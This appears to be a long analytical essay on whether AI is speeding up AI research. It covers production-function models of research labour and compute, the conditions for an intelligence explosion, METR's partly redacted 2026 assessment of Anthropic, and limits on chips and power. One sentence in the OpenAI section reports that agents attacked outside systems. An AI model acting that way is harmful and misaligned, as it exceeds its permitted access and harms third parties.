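Here l is the labour uplift, c is experiment compute as a multiple of what the company would otherwise have had, and s is how many times faster software progresses as a result. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. Greenblatt thinks labour's exponent could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.

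A labour uplift of ten here means that AI helps as much as making everyone ten times faster at everything, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to divide up the work and keep each other informed.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to software and one-third to training compute, which gives

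overall speed-up = ⅔ × s + ⅓

In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI really multiplied their labour by four, software would progress about 2.15 times as fast and AI overall about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought a multiplier of four very unlikely. He guessed 1.55, which would make AI progress 1.18 times as fast overall.

Cotra estimates how much more labour would be needed to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute and software had contributed equally to growth, software would have to progress three times as fast. With both exponents at 0.5 and no extra experiment compute, that would take nine times the labour, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra allows for software progressing two to three times as fast, so her estimate is four to nine times the labour. The table gives the labour uplift needed to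 double overall progress under other assumptions.

| Labour's exponent | If software supplied two-thirds of growth | If software supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt objected that this was far too high, and the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. But Anthropic's estimate is defensible if experiments matter much more than labour, since 40 is almost exactly the bottom-right figure in the table. Thomas Kwa's view, in a note for METR (2026), is closer to Greenblatt's. He guesses that research output would double at an uplift of about 3.5, which implies an exponent of 0.55.

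All these figures assume that experiment compute grows no faster than it would have anyway. If a company increases compute in step with labour, tripling software progress takes only three times the labour and three times the compute. Doubling the compute would cut the labour needed from nine times to 4.5 times.

Companies have good reason to add chips as AI speeds up their researchers, since faster researchers can use more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if Anthropic has done so, AI accounts for less than half of its recent acceleration, rather than the 80% estimated in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI's share partly depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them worth having, AI is still the underlying cause. But that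 part of the acceleration would end when the company could get no more chips.

### Ideas get harder to find

The uplifts in the table are enough to start a faster pace of progress but not to sustain it, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

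Economists often describe this with a growth equation:

g = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

A is the level of software, measured by how little training compute a given capability requires. L is research labour, g is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling A halves the growth rate. λ is how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

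Growth stays constant only if labour grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of labour then supports λ/β doublings of software. For chips, density doubled about 20 times while research labour doubled a little over four times, so the ratio was about five. Extra research can therefore give a good return even when ideas get much harder to find.

Cotra raises her estimate of the necessary uplift to about ten because of diminishing returns. Suppose software normally triples every year, AI doubles that pace, and λ and β are both 1. After six months, software is 1.7 times as advanced as it would have been, so research effort must grow by another factor of 1.7 to hold the new pace. If all of that growth has to come from labour with an exponent of 0.5, labour must triple. The fourfold uplift that started the acceleration must then become 12-fold, and after a full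 year 36-fold. If β is only half of λ, reaching 12-fold takes a year.

Anthropic's staff now report a 12-fold uplift, and Cotra notes that this fits her estimate well. The match is weak evidence, because people misjudge their own speed-up and the calculation is very sensitive to β.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI becomes able to do the whole of a researcher's job. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

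g = θ × A^(λ−β)

When AI does all the research, growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if β is greater. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In this model, that would happen only if λ were greater than β.

The condition is stricter if the company has a fixed amount of experiment compute. Research effort then grows only in proportion to labour raised to its exponent in the production function. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, 0.55 × λ must be greater than β. The table shows how long software takes to improve if the first doubling takes six months.

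| λ | β | Experiment compute | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 10 doublings | Months for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | grows with labour | 23 | 35 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | fixed | 33 | 75 | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | grows with labour | 40 | 121 | 21 |

The first two rows have the same λ and β, so the fixed compute alone turns an acceleration into a slowdown.

A fixed number of chips might still allow more and more experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so progress could keep accelerating without more chips. This efficiency helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas in training runs nearly as large as those for the newest models, better algorithms don't let them run more tests, because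 the number of tests is limited to their research compute divided by the compute in one such run.

### Can labour replace experiments?

The disagreement about bottlenecks is over the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, while above 1 an abundant input can largely replace a scarce one. The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

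| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 2.5 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 18 with 100 times. The smaller gap is hard to detect when nobody can measure labour uplift well, so the experience of laboratories so far is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. Greenblatt similarly trusts his own formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

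More labour can make up for fewer experiments if researchers choose their ideas more carefully, design better tests and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. But they eventually have to find out whether an idea works at full scale, and more careful thinking may not replace that test.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, σ should be high.

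Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, implying that labour could easily replace compute. For the second, they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages, because the models had grown so much. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

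The two estimates imply different conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, AI that fully replaces researchers causes explosive growth whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, because growth could then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

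Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers didn't separate researchers from other employees. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed the same over time. But the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

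OpenAI's survey of what its research staff would give up to keep coding agents allows another rough estimate of the labour exponent. If losing 40% of the team is as bad as losing 30% of its computing power, the exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function is about 0.41, lower than Greenblatt's 0.55. Doubling overall progress would then take a labour uplift of about nine times if software had supplied two-thirds of growth, and about 15 times if it had supplied half. The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that σ is 1, which the survey doesn't test. A company could learn more about σ by randomly giving some teams extra people and others extra compute.

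People can become a bottleneck in the same way as compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers AI that can do only a share α of research tasks, with humans doing the rest. If σ between tasks is below 1, then however much compute the company adds, its research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is four times what the humans could do alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is 100 times. When σ is close to zero, these limits fall to two and ten. A true 12-fold uplift would therefore mean that AI could already do at least 71% of research tasks at a σ of 0.5, or 92% at a σ near zero. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's records, in which agents fail at most longer tasks, though Anthropic's internal models may be better.

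### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses real data to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. Better AI increases research effort, which improves software, which makes AI better again. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

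They estimate two of the links. Research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so λ/β is about 1, meaning that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually gives about the same percentage increase in software efficiency. They also estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, based on the past relationship between training compute and ECI scores.

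There is hardly any data on the remaining link, from better AI to more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how strong the link would have to be for each extra ECI point to lead to enough extra research to produce another. They found that each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

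For comparison, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, each point of progress leads to about 0.56 of another point, which leads to about 0.3 of a point more, and so on until the effect dies out.

This feedback works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops the comparison and finds that feedback can pass the critical value of 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast while feedback is below 1. With feedback of 0.56, software would eventually progress about 2.3 times as fast as without it, because 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … is about 2.3.

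The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to research. Applying Greenblatt's exponent to the fourfold gain reduces the figure to about 5% per point and the feedback to about 0.3, so the feedback would have to be about three times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. If the uplift is 1.55-fold, as Greenblatt guesses, the feedback would have to be about ten times stronger.

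However, a different estimate of software progress could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by close to a factor of ten. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return on them is lower, which raises the threshold.

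The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to raise productivity by more than the last, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff now report a 12-fold gain, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both reports are accurate, that doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the company's models had gained fewer than about 4.5 points in between. But the error in these self-reports may have grown too.

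Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that researchers can easily check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and optimisation while its broader abilities improve more slowly.

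Software improvements may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until a company had enough compute to exploit them, and automating research couldn't remove that limit. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models only because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might find more improvements that work for models of the existing size.

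Cunningham and colleagues do not appear to have revised their estimate since METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The latest version of their paper is from 15 September, and as of 22 November, METR's list of notes includes the summary that Whitfill and Cunningham wrote for METR (2026) in July, but no update. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with their result, since feedback below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. A pace that kept rising while staff and compute grew no faster than before would be much harder to reconcile with it.

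## Evidence from inside a laboratory: METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026. Most other figures for how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that build the AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until the previous autumn, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. Readers can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

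### How METR did the work

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything was about to stop it. According to Zvi, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic let them see test scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, training compute in several areas, staff numbers, spending on agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

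Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but METR therefore saw much of the evidence through employees of the company it was assessing.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

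Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic could have given the same reason whether the evidence was strong or weak.

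Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence strengthens its case. METR's own description gives only limited support for that. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

METR takes no payment for this kind of work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic had its own interests too, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence of fast progress might attract investors, but evidence that the company had passed one of its own danger thresholds might deter them, so it is hard to say in which direction Anthropic's interests might have biased the assessment.

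Later assessments may reveal more. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The arrangement allows METR to publish without prior approval and Anthropic to redact only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. McCandlish describes the November assessment as separate from Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in the company.

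### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence and is less precise. METR puts the pace in October 2026 at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Each year, a company moving at 1.3 times its old pace would gain less than four months on the old trend, while a company moving at three times its old pace would gain two years.

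METR's estimate depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a system card is the document on abilities and risks that comes with a new model). Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models.

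Zvi notes that, based on released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at their old rate. He thinks the results from these internal models rule that out. This is a good argument that the rate of progress has increased, but it relies on a few months of results that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can reproduce. If Anthropic releases these models or close successors, outside testers will be able to check whether they score as well as the AECI implies.

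METR did not expect this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Most METR staff on the project now believe that the pace has roughly doubled, although they still disagree among themselves. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. When people conclude something they had thought unlikely, that is mild evidence that the data, including the data Anthropic redacted, were persuasive.

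### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. On this reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Part of the case is METR's confidence that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other possible causes remain, such as more computing power for experiments, more or better researchers, or a few unusually good ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since, so the 80% applies to October 2026 rather than the whole year.

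Anthropic staff gave METR accounts consistent with AI contributing a lot to research. They said that research moves faster mainly because AI helps people, and that little of the gain comes from work AI does entirely by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

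In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported a 12-fold productivity gain. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

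The 12-fold gain in the staff polls is compatible with METR's estimate if experiments matter much more than labour. In Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift with his lowest exponent on labour, 0.3, would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is almost exactly the speedup METR attributes to AI. With his central exponent of 0.55, it would make progress nearly three times as fast, at the very top of METR's range. If the central exponent is right, an uplift of a little under fourfold would be enough to produce METR's estimate, and the staff are overestimating their gain by a factor of three.

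### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates for months. The table lists the estimates that METR, Zvi and Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*) quote or describe.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| by July 2026 | Mythos system card | AI's overall effect is "well short of" a doubling |
| August 2026 | Risk report, public version | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
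| August 2026 | Risk report, private version | just below 2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| autumn 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |

The rows cover two different quantities, so they shouldn't be read as one series. The Mythos card and the August report concern the speed-up that AI causes. The Haiku figure, like METR's 1.9, concerns how fast the models' scores rise, whatever the cause. Scores could rise faster even if the speed-up caused by AI stayed the same.

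The August risk report is the most awkward of these documents for Anthropic. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from other numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

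The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and that figure could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is close to even. Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would reasonably have thought that chance much smaller. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

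In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagrees about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which it thinks those models had plausibly crossed by then.

METR had been harsher about the February report, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's staff heard something close to this at Anthropic a few months later. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and the staff survey, whose results it only summarised.

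### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research AI does rather than how fast the research goes. It uses a rating scale that Epoch AI developed, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises.

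Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, including the 26% that Claude led, AI did at least large chunks under close human direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

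The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the rise from 1% to 26% makes it look. The index counts work as led by AI only once it passes a threshold. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them all past it by August. Another improvement of the same size would raise the index less if the remaining tasks were much harder.

The 26% is also a poor guide to speed unless we know how long people spend supervising AI. Suppose the shares correspond to shares of researchers' time. If work led by AI took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast. To reach the earlier calculation's nearly fourfold uplift, AI would also have to make the other 74% about three times as fast. That is possible, since AI collaborates on most of it, but the index doesn't measure how much time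 this collaboration saves.

Business Today also reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for making such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index will be too high if the AI judges overrate work by similar models, and changing the judge could move the index even if the work stayed the same.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

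Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace that has doubled or is about to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra read the policy and METR's assessment and wrote that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work.

Her reading is reasonable but uncertain. The best estimate is that the AECI is growing at 1.9 times its old rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the rate has already doubled. The words "about to" make the threshold easier to meet, since a pace of 1.9 that is still rising will soon reach two. A stricter reading would require AI's contribution alone to double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it raises the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate.

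The choice of baseline could make the estimated speedup too small or too large. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and AI may already have been speeding up research by the end of that period. If so, the pace without AI would have been slower, and today's pace would be a larger multiple of it. The policy, however, sets the baseline as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered. If the period included a slow stretch, its average would fall below that rate and make today's multiple look too large.

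McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to judge this about itself, because crossing the threshold has consequences for the company and the evidence is consistent with either answer.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later pace look fast by comparison. If the company's typical pace were 25% higher than the one METR measured for those years, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

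The industry's record gives some reason to take this seriously. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score from any company has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with little sign of further acceleration in 2026. If Anthropic had been improving at that rate and then went 1.9 times as fast, it would have gained about 28 points in the last year. If it had started level with its best rival, it would now be about 13 points ahead, which is most of a year's progress at the industry's rate. A lead that large should show in its released models, though it might exist only in the unreleased ones.

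But suppose Anthropic had been improving by only ten points a year. Its new pace would then be 19 points, which is faster than the industry's but not dramatically so. Much of the measured acceleration would come from a company that had been behind and learned to do what its rivals could already do. (These sums assume that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as a point on Epoch AI's.)

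Anthropic was catching up commercially. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Revenue can grow for reasons other than better models, so it is only loosely connected to research, but the difference shows that Anthropic's growth rates may not be typical of the industry.

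Catching up with rivals explains the acceleration in late 2025 better than in the summer of 2026. A company that copies its rivals' methods should slow down once it has caught up, and by February 2026 Anthropic's models had some of the longest time horizons on METR's chart. After that, Anthropic had few public successes left to copy. Yet the unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the acceleration. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered a lot at first and AI's contribution grew later.

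### More computing power for experiments

The most important objection to the 80% figure concerns experiment compute. METR's confident finding is about training compute, which a company can keep on its old trend while giving its researchers far more chips for testing ideas. Tadepalli argues that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

If training compute grows as before and software supplies two-thirds of progress, overall progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace requires software to improve about 2.35 times as fast. With no extra experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula requires a labour uplift of 4.7. But if Anthropic has 2.6 times as much experiment compute as it would have had on its old trend, an uplift of about 2.2 is enough. Compute and labour then each multiply the pace of software progress by about 1.5, so they contribute equally to the software speed-up.

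A 2.6-fold increase over the old trend would be large, but it isn't implausible for a company whose revenue is growing tenfold a year. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing how its experiment compute has changed, even without saying what the experiments were. Until it does, the estimate that AI's share is "more than half" is a guess that depends partly on trusting METR's reading of evidence that isn't public.

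METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving still holds despite this objection, because the 1.9 figure includes progress from every source. But the objection matters for the forecast, since a speed-up from extra chips would end when the extra supply ended.

### Well-specified tasks

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI mostly measures those. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade such tasks automatically. METR is less sure how the acceleration applies to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The models did poorly on METR's two open-ended tasks later that month, which is a reason not to assume that the acceleration extends to messy tasks.

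METR also says the index might be too low, because its growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. This could happen if customers and researchers get little from an agent that often fails but a great deal from one they can leave alone for an afternoon. A small rise on the index could then make a large practical difference. The two errors point in opposite directions, and METR does not claim to know which is larger.

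### No bottleneck in sight

METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It infers a serious risk of still faster acceleration, because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently and Anthropic is automating more of its research.

This is one of the hardest of METR's main findings for outsiders to assess. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR adds that its understanding of them changed several times during the 11 weeks as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. That view might well have changed again with another week of work.

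The finding also concerns only obstacles that would prevent progress, not those that would keep it from speeding up. Diminishing returns could hold Anthropic at twice its old pace indefinitely without contradicting the finding. It also covers a single year, which is too short to include limits on power supplies or chip production that might appear later in the decade.

### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have reported on themselves, and neither describes a comparable speed-up. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen only slightly faster than the industry's, and Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but it gives no rate of progress.

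The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI counts against the view that AI is now speeding up AI research generally. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if agents can nearly double a company's pace, OpenAI's should have risen noticeably too. Anthropic's internal models may be better, or Anthropic may have been catching up. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked outside systems, which probably held its figure down. If agents are the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's index should start rising clearly faster in 2027, as the research its agents helped with in 2026 reaches finished models.

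## Evidence from physical and practical limits

METR found nothing likely to stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. Most AGI forecasts cover a longer period, so they also depend on how many chips factories can make and how much electricity data centres can get. Capability trends show scores over time, but models improved partly because companies trained them with several times more compute each year. If companies can't keep increasing compute that fast, progress should slow, and no one could predict the slowdown from past scores.

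### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record grew about fourfold a year over that period. Companies rarely publish these figures, and larger runs may well exist.

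Other measures of compute have grown more slowly. The figures for supercomputers come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and those for chip sales from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
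| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because companies can give training a larger share of the chips, run them for longer, or use less precise arithmetic, which is faster. But the share can't exceed 100%, and companies can reduce precision only so far.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the chip supply. The leading companies now have less room to outpace that supply than they had in 2020.

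### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. The table shows how large a run each limit would allow. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

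| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

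A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach that size in early 2029. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales, it would take until early 2032.

### Chips and memory

The chip supply has roughly kept up with Epoch AI's expectations. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029. The 2024 study's central estimate of 100 million for a single training run would then be about an eighth of that total.

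That projection needs four more years of rapid growth. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI models' output is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run the models is growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even if the world started with five times the capacity it needed, demand would catch up in about 18 months. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because only the AI companies know how large the models in use are. But Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that developers were already complaining about usage limits in May 2026.

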